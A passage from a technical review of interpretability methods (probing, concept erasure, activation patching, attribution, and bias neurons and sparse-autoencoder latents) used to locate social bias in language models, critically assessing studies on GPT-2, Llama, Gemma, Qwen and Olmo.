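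Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that the models first suppress gender and later reconstruct it, but compression alone can't establish this. Low compression means that a probe needs more examples to learn gender, which could be present throughout in a form that is harder to learn. A random network is also a demanding baseline here, because it still passes on which words the text contains, and a single "she" reveals gender. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define readable gender as bias, whereas this report classes it as a demographic attribute.

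In their experiments, retraining BERT-base with more dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made its outputs less stereotyped on all three bias benchmarks. But compression at the last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63, meaning that gender became easier to read from that layer. Training BERT-large on text with the gendered words swapped lowered its compression from 23.08 to 11.98 when done during the original training, but only to 20.34 when done afterwards.

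In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) tested whether this carries over to groups other than women and men. They trained linear probes and small neural networks for many identity groups on eight datasets, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's embedding models. The linear probes did better on average, but by a negligible margin (an effect size of 0.079), so a linear probe is usually enough. The neural networks did better on Jigsaw, the largest dataset, so there may be non-linear structure that the other datasets were too small to reveal.

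These probes could also detect attributes, though how well they did so depended mostly on the dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, linear probes scored 0.97 or more for gender in biographies, where the labels come from pronouns, and 0.11 to 0.23 for the targets of implicit hate speech. Inconsistent labels may explain part of the difference, and the chance level on this scale is lower for rarer groups. Schröder and colleagues probed only the last layer, so their results don't show how the attributes are distributed across layers.

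An attribute can also be hard to read in a model whose outputs follow the stereotype. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the additional training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Alignment reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% when they asked it directly whether it agreed with racial stereotypes. But alignment increased stereotypical pairings from 64.1% to 91.4% when the model had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

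One experiment inserted the 8-billion-parameter model's activations for "black" and "white" from the matching task into a question about whether a hidden word refers to race or colour. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise for "race", averaged over layers. It was 0.188 for the aligned model and −0.022 for the base model. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it can represent race when the context is clear. Like a probe, this method reads an attribute from activations, but it needs no trained classifier.

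Sun and colleagues made the model represent race by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", which reduced stereotypical pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. They suspect, but did not test directly, that recognising race triggers the model's safety training. However, if the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may partly reflect colour symbolism. Sun and colleagues still count this as bias because a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial.

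BiasLens, a method by Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, tries to read associations. For a concept such as "doctor", GPT-4o writes 150 sentences about it, and a probe at each layer learns to separate them from random web text. The method then takes a neutral prompt and pushes the activations along the probe's direction, layer by layer, until each probe is 99.9% confident that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder converts the last layer's activations, with and without the push, into latents, and the difference between the two (after normalising) is the concept's vector $C$. The bias score compares two cosines:

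$$S = \left|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{female}})\right|$$

In Gemma 2 2B, for example, "pain" scored 0.117 for male against female and 0.001 for white against black. The score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which gender is closer to "pain".

BiasLens has had limited validation. On both Gemma models, its score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with one established measure of bias, but that test used six concepts, such as food and service in reviews, with positive and negative sentiment in place of social groups. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score's correlation with another measure was −0.94. For gender and occupations, its correlation with an older association test ranged from 0.42 to 0.79. BiasLens also can't show which layers hold an association, because it intervenes at every layer and compares the concepts only at the last.

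### Erasing a concept

Probes become more informative if we use them to remove a concept and then check whether it is gone. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that early debiasing methods for word embeddings removed a gender direction but left gender recoverable from what remained. Removing one direction does not move "nurse" away from "receptionist", and if words with the same stereotype still lie close together, a new probe can identify them.

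Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the procedure, each time training a new probe on the remaining activations and removing its direction, until no probe beats chance. This can destroy a lot of unrelated information. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) tried to remove part-of-speech information from BERT-base with INLP, and 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions without fully removing the concept.

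LEACE, their own method, deleted 17. It rests on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average activation. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible change. For two groups, let $\delta$ be the difference between their averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. The formula then reduces to

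$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction measures how far $x$ lies towards one group, and the formula subtracts that much of $\delta$.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's last layer, again with Bias in Bios. Probes for gender fell to chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicts occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But much of the gap returned (0.158) when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations. This can happen because LEACE equalises the average activations for all women and all men, but the averages for female and male nurses, for example, can still differ. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026)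 relates LEACE to a later variant, SPLINCE, which also preserves the activations' covariance with the task label, such as occupation.

To find out whether several layers can supply a concept, we can erase it after one layer and let the rest of the model run. Suppose we erase $v$ right after layer 2 of the four-layer toy model. Under persistence, the amount of $v$ stays at zero. Under joint computation, layers 3 and 4 add their usual quarters, and the total ends at 0.5. Under redundancy, layer 3 writes the full amount of $v$ when it is missing, so the total returns to 1. New probes at the later layers might score equally well in the last two cases, so we would have to measure the distance between the groups and compare it with the distance in the intact run.

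If a concept returns at full strength after erasure, that is evidence of redundancy, but we first have to exclude simpler explanations. Attention could copy gender from another token, so the erasure has to cover every position. A later MLP could also recover gender from a trace that linear probes miss. For example, if women's names end up at +1 and −1 along some axis and men's names at 0, the averages are equal, but a non-linear function can separate the groups. A later layer may also derive gender from a clue such as an occupation, which would be a stereotype association rather than a backup of the gender information in the name.

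For comparison, *concept scrubbing*, also by Belrose and colleagues, erases the concept at every layer. It works from first to last because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. If the output stays biased after erasure at one layer but not after scrubbing from that layer onwards, later layers must have been restoring or adding the concept. For social bias, this test is so far only a proposal. Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on parts of speech, where it raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. They ask for tests on narrower concepts, and none of the four probing studies above erased a concept at one layer to see whether it returned.

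### Readable information may be unused

A probe finds whatever direction separates the labelled groups. Later layers read the residual stream through their own weights, and if those weights don't pick up that direction, the information doesn't affect the output, even if the probe is accurate. Parts of speech in BERT may be an example. Probes detect them best in the earlier layers, but erasing them at any single layer up to about the eighth changed the model's predictions only mildly, and erasing them at layer 11 had the largest effect. Either BERT makes little use of the information in those early layers, or later layers restore it after it is erased, and a probe on the intact model can't distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, the layer where a probe detects gender best need not be the layer where gender affects the output.

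## Which layers and components drive biased outputs?

To find out whether a model uses the gender information at a given layer, we have to change that information during a run and see whether the output changes. The standard method is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one word and copy activations from one run into the other.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to the study of bias. One of their pairs is "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". They measure which pronoun the model prefers as a ratio,

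$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

which is 1 if the model has no preference. After the nurse prompt, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ was about 0.14. After the man prompt it gave 31.5% and 2.4%, so $y$ was about 13.1. The *total effect* of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

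Only part of this effect concerns a stereotype. Raising the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 1 would remove the preference for "she" after "nurse", and this accounts for 2.0 logits of the shift. The remaining 2.6 logits, from 1 to 13.1, reflect that "man" takes the pronoun "he". A component that merely passes on the gender of the word "man" can therefore look like an important source of bias. Replacing "nurse" with another occupation instead of "man" would avoid this problem.

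Vig and colleagues then ask how much of the total effect passes through a particular component $z$, such as one attention head. Write $y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})$ for the ratio after the nurse prompt when the head has the value it takes in the man run. The *indirect effect* is the change that flows through the head, and the *direct effect* is the change that bypasses it:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 \qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{y(\text{man}, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

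The N stands for "natural". An indirect effect of 1 means that giving this head its "man" value doubles the ratio for the nurse, from 0.14 to 0.28. McGrath and colleagues used "direct effect" differently, to mean a layer's immediate contribution to the output.

### Patching the residual stream or one component

We measure the indirect effect by *activation patching*. We run the man prompt, store one activation, and then run the nurse prompt with the stored activation in place of the original. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) lists a head's output, an MLP's hidden activations and the entire residual stream at some layer as things one could patch. Patching the residual stream at one position after layer 8 replaces the embedding and everything that layers 1 to 8 have added there, while patching the MLP of layer 8 replaces only what that MLP adds.

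In the four-layer toy model, suppose the nurse run ends with an amount 1 of the direction $v$ and the man run contains none. Under persistence, where only layer 2 writes $v$, patching the residual stream after layers 1 to 4 has effects of $(0, 1, 1, 1)$, while patching each layer's own write has effects of $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. Under joint computation, the effects are $(0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1)$ for the residual stream and 0.25 for each layer's own write. In both cases, patching the stream measures the total amount of $v$ written so far, so layer 4 gets the full score even if it writes nothing.

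When we patch the vector at the last word, the effect goes from 0 to 100% over the depth of any model, wherever the model computed the difference between the two prompts. Before layer 1, the patch does nothing because both prompts have "that" in this position. After the final layer, inserting the vector from the man run reproduces that run's prediction exactly, because the model computes its output scores from this vector alone.

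The effect of patching the second word, "nurse", falls from 100% at the embedding to 0 after the last layer. Replacing the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the prompt, whereas a patch after the last layer comes too late for any attention block to carry it to "that". Researchers can therefore locate bias in early or late layers depending on which word they patch. The layers where the effect changes are more informative, but even a sharp rise at layer 8 could mean only that layer 8 copied the information from another word.

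Scoring components one at a time can also favour late layers. Suppose ten heads each carry a tenth of the evidence that the nurse is a woman to the last word's position, and a late MLP turns the sum into a preference for "she". Patching the MLP would then produce the whole effect, while patching any one head would produce a tenth of it. The MLP would rank first even though it depends on all ten heads.

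### Scoring thousands of components

Patching every component separately takes a run for each, so researchers often use gradients instead. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, scored edges, meaning the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component's input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. *Edge attribution patching* estimates the effect of each one on a bias measure $L$ as

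$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{man}} - e_{\text{nurse}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

where $e$ is the signal along the edge and the gradient comes from the nurse run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The estimate assumes that the output responds to $e$ along a straight line, so it can be wrong if the swap is large or if some later component has saturated.

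Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, scored individual MLP neurons with *integrated gap gradients*. For the nurse prompt, let $G$ be the gap $p(\text{she}) - p(\text{he})$ and let $w$ be a neuron's activation. The method raises the activation from zero to $w$ in $m = 20$ steps and adds up the gradients:

$$\text{IG}^2 = \frac{w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial G\left(\frac{k}{m}w\right)}{\partial w} \approx G(w) - G(0)$$

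The approximation on the right follows from basic calculus, so the score is close to what we would get by switching off only this neuron. A dormant backup neuron therefore scores zero.

The score also compares the neuron's value with zero rather than with its value in the man run. A neuron that pushes "she" by the same amount in every sentence, whether about a nurse or a man, would have no effect under patching but would score high here. Neurons that directly promote particular words in the output could plausibly produce such scores, and many of them are likely to be in the last layers.

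### Gender bias in GPT-2

The two earliest intervention studies are now mainly of historical interest because both concentrate on GPT-2. Vig and colleagues tested versions with up to 1.5 billion parameters. To study attention, they used WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and swapped each head's attention weights from the pronoun to earlier words. In GPT-2 Small, swapping the weights in ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of swapping them in all heads. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5, counting from 0.

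They patched neurons at the occupation in 2,873 prompts like the one about the nurse. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a word's representation at some layer, with the embedding as layer 0. Patching only 4% of the neurons reproduced the full effect, and 57% of those neurons were in the embedding and the first layer. But the prompts differ only in the occupation, so swapping its whole embedding must produce the full effect. The set-up therefore partly explains why so many of the neurons were in early layers. The small number of neurons needed is more informative, because the set-up doesn't guarantee that so few would be enough.

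Vig and colleagues also describe gender bias as synergistic. In GPT-2 Small, the separate effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, while patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3. The ratio $y$ would produce such a gap even if the neurons only added their contributions, so the gap does not show that they interact strongly.

If two components each supplied half of the logit shift in the nurse example, each would multiply the ratio by about 9.7 and so have an effect of 8.7. Their separate effects would add up to about 17, but their combined effect would be 92.6. If the same shift were split among thousands of neurons, the separate effects would add up to only about 4.5, the size of the shift in logits. For an average effect of 112.3, the same calculation gives about 4.7, close to the 4.0 that Vig and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because it uses averages over very different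 prompts. Still, their figures don't establish that the neurons interact.

The heads seemed to work independently, since their separate effects added up to within 11.3% of the joint effect. The metric may explain this contrast too, because the total effect in GPT-2 Small on WinoBias was only 0.25, and the ratio is nearly additive for changes that small.

*Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), an early study that did not intervene on the model, computed a bias score from BERT's attention maps and found that the score rose and fell within every layer.

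Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, asked whether different methods would find the same heads. They patched the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small at the last word of 5,083 occupation prompts and compared three ways of choosing the important ones:

- Causal mediation ranks heads by their individual indirect effects and takes the top ten.
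- Automated circuit discovery goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the gap between the pronouns.
- DiffMask+, their own method, learns which heads to swap, all at once, so that the pronoun changes as much as possible and the other predictions as little as possible.

All three methods ranked the same five heads in their top ten, and most of the heads they selected were in the last four layers. This agreement is some evidence that the search procedures are reliable, but all three used the same prompts and the same kind of swap, so an error in either could affect all the results.

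Chintam and colleagues also retrained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They then tested the model on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. GPT-2 originally preferred the more stereotypical sentence in 58% of the gender pairs. Retraining the DiffMask+ heads reduced this to 55%, while retraining ten other heads chosen at random left it at 58%.

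On WinoBias, however, the score fell from 63% to 62% with the selected heads, 61% with the random ones and 60% with all attention in the last four layers, so the selected heads had no advantage. Chintam and colleagues suggest that different datasets measure different forms of gender bias, which may depend on different components.

### Larger models and other kinds of bias

Chandna and colleagues extended the search to nationality and to Llama-2, which has about 6.5 billion parameters. They compared prompts such as "Afghan people are so" with the same prompt about Emiratis, a nationality for which they had seen no bias in the outputs. For gender, they replaced occupations like "doctor" with "broadcaster", whose continuations were the most gender-neutral. This avoids the problem with the word "man". They measured the total probability of positive words, or of male words for gender, among the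 model's ten most likely continuations.

They conclude that a few layers hold most of the important edges. These were layers 2 to 6 in GPT-2 Small, mainly layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 in GPT-2 Large, and layers 0 to 11, 30 and 31 in Llama-2. The Llama-2 edges are not narrowly localized, since they span 14 of its 32 layers. Reducing the bias measure by 90% also required removing up to 40% of the top edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. Removing so many connections may stop a model from producing sensible text, which would lower the measure for reasons unrelated to bias.

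The strongest edge often ran from the last MLP to the output scores. In Llama-2, this edge scored between 0.25 and 0.33 on the gender prompts, while the next one scored at most 0.15. The way one counts edges may partly explain this. The last MLP has only one outgoing edge, which carries all of its influence, while the first MLP in GPT-2 Small divides its influence among 408 edges. Even so, the embedding's edges into the first layer scored highest for gender in that model.

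Corrupting far fewer edges also reduced the bias, but it made the models worse at other tasks. Corrupting the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small (1.2% of the total) reduced bias by 20% to 36%, depending on the prompts. For "Afghan people are so", bias fell by 36%, but performance fell by 23% on a test of grammatical judgement and by 20% on a test of recognising names. For gender, the losses were below 3%. In Llama-2, corrupting 3,000 edges reduced gender bias by 25% to 29% and performance on the two tests by 4% to 7%. In GPT-2 Large, one of the nationality measures became 9% worse. Some of these edges therefore also affect other abilities, and a drop in the bias measure doesn't show that they are specific to stereotypes.

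The important edges were also unstable. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality prompt left little overlap with the original top edges, though the edges for two different gender prompts overlapped substantially. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare also changed them. A list of edges may therefore locate the stereotype only for one prompt in one version of a model.

Gamboa and colleagues studied more recent models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Olmo-3-7B, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. Their prompts take CrowS-Pairs sentences, remove the group, and ask for the missing word, for example in "[blank] are always too sensitive about things". They covered seven kinds of bias and kept the 500 neurons with the highest scores. In Llama, which has about 458,000 MLP neurons, most of the selected ones were in layers 31 and 32, the last two. (They count from 1, so these correspond to Chandna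 and colleagues' layers 30 and 31.)

Disability was the exception, with its neurons more concentrated in layers 1, 2, 7, 8 and 11. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that Llama may learn and process ableism differently from other biases. But disability also had the fewest prompts, 184 across three languages and none in Filipino, so the difference needs to be confirmed on a larger set of prompts.

To check their selection, they set the selected neurons to zero and gave the models ambiguous BBQ questions. The bias score fell from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama (85%), from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma (22%) and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo (26%). For comparison, they did the same with neurons that are more often active on biased sentences than on Wikipedia text. This lowered the scores by only 20%, 1% and 5%, so a neuron's activity on biased text is a poor guide to its influence on the output.

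The large drop in Llama needs some caution. The score is

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \left( 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{biased}} + n_{\text{other}}} - 1 \right)$$

where the counts cover answers that name one of the two people. A model that chose between them at random would score zero, so general damage can look like fairness. On tests of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 53% to 43%, compared with a fall from 41% to 39% in Olmo. Olmo's reduction of 26% is therefore cleaner evidence than Llama's 85%. The score also covers only the 150 stereotypes on which each model was most biased at the start, where a disturbance has more room to lower it than to raise it.

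These neurons' effect on BBQ answers suggests that they do more than promote words like "women" in the output. The method selected them with prompts that ask for a group's name, whereas the BBQ answers were single letters. A neuron that only promoted the word "women" should have little influence on whether the model answers A or B.

### Why the locations differ

| Study | Model | What they changed | Prompts | Main location |
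|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Attention weights from the pronoun | WinoBias | Layers 4 and 5 |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Neurons at the occupation | Occupations | Embedding and first layer |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Head outputs at the last word | Occupations | Last four layers |
| Chandna and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Edges | Nationalities, occupations | Layers 2 to 6 |
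| Chandna and colleagues | Llama-2 | Edges | Nationalities, occupations | Layers 0 to 11, and the last two |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP neurons | Missing group names | Last two layers |

The first four rows concern the same model, so differences between models can't explain their conflicting results. Chintam and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Vig and colleagues over attention heads to the datasets. WinoBias requires identifying whom a pronoun refers to, whereas the occupation prompts require predicting the pronoun. The interventions also differed, with one study swapping attention weights and the other head outputs.

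For the occupation prompts, most of the results would fit a single multi-step circuit. Early layers could add "probably a woman" to the representation of "nurse", later heads could copy this to the last word, "that", and the last MLPs could turn it into a higher score for "she". Patching at the occupation would then point to early layers, patching heads at the last word would point to late layers, and scoring connections to the output would point to the last MLP. Chintam and colleagues propose the copying step, citing earlier work on how models recall facts. But none of these studies traced the whole chain, for instance by patching an early component and measuring how much the late heads then pass on.

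The kinds of bias also differ. Swapping "nurse" for "man" mixes a stereotype association with a demographic attribute, while a preference for positive words after "Afghan people are so" is a judgement about a group. There is no reason to expect the model to compute all of these in the same layers.

Two studies that ask a similar question can get different answers because of their prompts. Chandna and colleagues found almost no shared edges between gender and nationality, and a check with sparse features also found little overlap. But Gamboa and colleagues found that, in Llama, gender and nationality were among the categories that shared the most neurons with the others. They used the same instruction for every kind of bias, "Fill in the first blank with the most appropriate word", so some of the shared neurons may help carry out that instruction. Chandna and colleagues used entirely different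 sentences for gender and nationality, so some of their edges may differ because of the wording.

The two studies' findings on further training are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Chandna and colleagues observed that it replaced many of a model's important connections, while Gamboa and colleagues compared eight checkpoints from Olmo's post-training and found that the distribution of neurons over layers barely changed. Both could be true of the same model if most of the new connections were in the same layers as the old ones.

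### Do few components mean few layers?

Small sets of components have large effects on biased outputs, which supports a local account. Ten attention heads matched the effect of all 144 on WinoBias, and 500 of Olmo's roughly 352,000 neurons accounted for a quarter of the measured bias. Such small sets could not have these effects if a model spread the computation evenly across all its components, so an even spread is unlikely, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

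But a small set of components can be spread across many layers. The important edges in GPT-2 Large were in layers as far apart as 9 and 35. None of the studies found a single layer that determined the gender of the pronoun after "The nurse said that" by itself, although one could in principle do so if its attention block copied the occupation to "that" and its MLP turned the occupation into a gender.

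The rankings would also miss any backup components that become active only when others are disabled. The local results therefore narrow down where to look, but they do not distinguish between joint computation, a multi-step circuit and redundancy. Vig and colleagues compared separate and joint effects for neurons and attention heads, but the ratio they used distorts the comparison. The other three studies mostly used their scores to select components, not to test how layers combine.

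### Patching a single direction

A component usually handles many features at once, so patching all of it moves more than gender. *Subspace patching* moves only the part of an activation $x$ that lies along a chosen unit direction $v$:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{nurse}} + \left( (x_{\text{man}} - x_{\text{nurse}}) \cdot v \right) v$$

Researchers often find the direction $v$ by training it to change the output as much as possible. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can produce a direction that the intact model doesn't use.

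Suppose that an MLP's hidden activations differ between the nurse and man runs by 2 along a direction $d$, but the MLP's output weights ignore $d$. Activity along a second direction $r$, orthogonal to $d$, would push the output towards "he", but it is the same in both runs. Neither direction therefore contributes to the difference in output between the prompts. The two runs differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v = (d + r)/\sqrt{2}$, so patching the man run's value along $v$ into the nurse run adds $d + r$ to the nurse activation. The patch thus uses a difference along $d$ to raise the activation along $r$ by 1, which moves the output towards "he".

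Patching a direction in an MLP can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant, and MLPs have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP compresses 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction on the name-completion task, in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to this problem. They also show that a small edit to an MLP's weights can insert a fact through the same kind of pathway, whether or not the fact was already there. So if editing a layer removes a stereotype, that doesn't prove the layer held it.

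In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as a property of distributed representations, since activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the ignored part of $v$ and checks whether the rest still has a similar effect.

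Their counterexample is a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output, and Makelov and colleagues themselves treat it as the right answer. Patching that unit from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output to 5. After we remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, the same patch gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

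Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. Patching the MLPs along the learned direction produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 answers 91.6% of the original task's examples correctly. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch moved the logits towards that answer, which can detect changes too small to alter the prediction.

The counterexample is a convincing objection to the test, but the danger remains for anyone trying to locate a stereotype. Patching the whole component helps distinguish the two examples. In the copying network, patching all three hidden units changes the output to 5, so the layer does carry the signal. In the nurse example, patching the entire MLP changes nothing, because $r$ is the same in both runs. If patching a single direction in a layer turns "she" into "he" but patching the whole layer doesn't,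 the result shows what the layer could be made to do, not how the model arrived at "she".

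## Does bias act on the output where it can be read?

Tumurchuluun and colleagues applied probes and patching to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using MBBQ questions in four languages and six social categories. The probes performed best in the middle of each model, but the influence on the answer, as estimated by patching, was greatest at the last layer. The two peaks were 53% of the model's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. This gap could come from the models themselves or from what each method measures.

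### What the probe had to distinguish

The probe's texts came from scenes in which the evidence contradicts the stereotype. In the scene about booking a cab, for example, the text describes the grandson as struggling with the app. One version ended with the correct answer, "grandson", and the other with the stereotyped answer, "grandfather". For each layer, Tumurchuluun and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the whole text and trained a logistic regression to tell the two versions apart.

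The reported scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two classes and averages the results, so guessing scores about 0.5. In Llama, the score began to rise around layer 8, peaked at 0.845 at layer 15 of 32, then fell. Qwen and Gemma peaked at 0.894 and 0.899, at layers 21 to 23. Scores were highest for socioeconomic status and lowest for sexual orientation.

The stereotyped answer is always wrong in these texts, so a probe that detects whether an answer contradicts the text would score as well as one that detects stereotypes. Models seem to compute something like correctness at these depths. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of a model's true-or-false judgment on plain factual statements. In Llama-3-8B, it was a single neuron in layer 18.

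The study's controls don't address this problem. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance (0.494 to 0.498), stronger regularisation lowered the scores without moving the peak, and the probe's weights did not grow suddenly at the peak layer. These checks make it unlikely that the probe was fitting noise, but a probe for correctness would pass all of them. The results for OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, are also ambiguous. Its peak score was 0.757 in English and averaged 0.556 in the other three languages, as we would expect if the model often couldn't determine whether an answer fitted a Turkish text.

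One could separate the two explanations by applying the trained probe, unchanged, to scenes where the evidence supports the stereotype and "grandfather" is correct. The probe would group "grandfather" with the stereotyped answers if it detects stereotypes, or with the correct answers if it detects correctness. The appendices don't include this test.

### Why the influence peaks at the last layer

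For the second measurement, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used the same kind of gradient estimate that Chandna and colleagues applied to edges, but applied it to the residual stream after each layer. It estimates how much patching the residual stream from a clean run into a corrupted run would change $m$, the logit of the correct option minus that of its strongest competitor. In one comparison, the clean prompt includes the sentence about the grandson and the corrupted prompt omits it. In Llama, the average size of the estimated change was 0.394 at the last layer and 0.237 over all layers.

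The method itself produces much of this peak, because it patches the whole residual stream rather than one layer's contribution. If the patch covers only the last token, its effect must reach 100% at the last layer in any model. If it covers every token, an exact patch would have the full effect at every layer, and any slope would come from errors in the gradient estimate. Those errors are likely to be largest in early layers, because most of the non-linear computation happens after them. The paper doesn't specify which tokens the patch covers, and its appendices don't include a version that patches attention blocks or MLPs separately.

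Attribution peaks at the last layer in all three models, so the gap between the peaks is just the distance from the probe's best layer to the end of the model. But attribution became detectable before the probe score peaked in all three. In Llama, this happened at layer 11, three layers after the probe score began to rise and four layers before it peaked. In Qwen and Gemma, it happened at layer 17. The results therefore don't support the claim in one of the paper's captions that the information is readable for a third to a half of the network before it shapes the output.

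The two measurements also use different inputs. The probe's texts include an answer, so the probe may detect how the model represents an answer it has been given. The attribution prompts stop before the answer, so the model still has to choose one.

A second comparison contrasted prompts that had a counter-stereotypical target with prompts that had a stereotypical one. Attributions in the late layers were consistently negative, which Tumurchuluun and colleagues interpret as those layers pushing the prediction away from the stereotype. But if $m$ measures preference for the answer that the corrupted prompt's evidence supports, inserting activations from a prompt with the opposite evidence should lower $m$ in any model that follows the evidence.

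The gap also doesn't show how many layers compute the stereotype. If layer 15 alone wrote the relevant feature at the last token and the residual stream carried it forward, an exact patch would have the same effect at every later layer, and small errors in the estimate would determine which layer appeared to have the largest effect.

### Removing one latent at a time

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also searched for individual sparse-autoencoder latents by comparing each latent's activity on the stereotyped answer with its activity on the alternative ("grandfather" against "grandson") in ambiguous scenes. They kept the three latents with the largest difference for each category, layer and type of activation. They then switched off the selected residual-stream latents one at a time and measured the change in bias on a different test set, SHADES, in English, Spanish and Dutch.

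The selected latents mostly look like demographic attributes. Of the 139 Llama latents with a published description, 123 matched the category they were selected for, and they responded to things such as old age, pronouns, kinship words, autism and body weight. The method almost guarantees this, because "grandfather" and "grandson" differ in age. A latent for old age does not itself represent the stereotype that old people are bad with phones, though the stereotype could depend on it.

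Removing these latents changed the bias score in both directions. For disability, the average effect was an increase of 0.280 with one set of autoencoders and a decrease of 0.090 with another. The overall results also depended heavily on the autoencoders:

| Autoencoders | Latents active at once | Mean change in bias | Tests showing a significant reduction | Latents with similar effects across languages |
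|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 of 32,768 | −0.0553 | 9.6% | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | about 158 of 16,384 | −0.0156 | 3.1% | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | about 10,827 of 32,768 | +0.0002 | 1.8% | 7% |
| Qwen-Multi | about 26,893 of 32,768 | −0.0008 | 4.3% | 6% |

The two multilingual sets are barely sparse. When 27,000 latents are active together, removing one is unlikely to matter, whatever role the concept plays in the model. With the usual two-sided 5% threshold, about 2.5% of tests would show a significant reduction by chance, so only the Llama-Scope figure is clearly above chance. Even that figure needs checking, because the intervention replaces the residual stream with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it. Unless the baseline run did the same, part of the change comes from reconstruction error.

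The figures for languages should also be compared with chance. Tumurchuluun and colleagues call a latent language-agnostic if the standard deviation of its effects across languages is less than half their average size. If the effects in three languages were independent random numbers around zero, roughly 7% to 11% of latents would still pass, depending on the formula for the standard deviation. In three of the four sets, the share that passed is at or below that level. The criterion also favours latents with large effects, which may be why the language-agnostic ones had larger average effects in Llama-Scope. In Gemma-Scope, this pattern reversed for English and Spanish and was absent in the multilingual sets.

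No latent had similar effects across all social categories. This is some evidence against a general "stereotype" feature, but Tumurchuluun and colleagues chose the latents separately for each category, which made such a feature harder to find. There is no reason to expect that removing a latent for old age would change stereotypes about sexual orientation.

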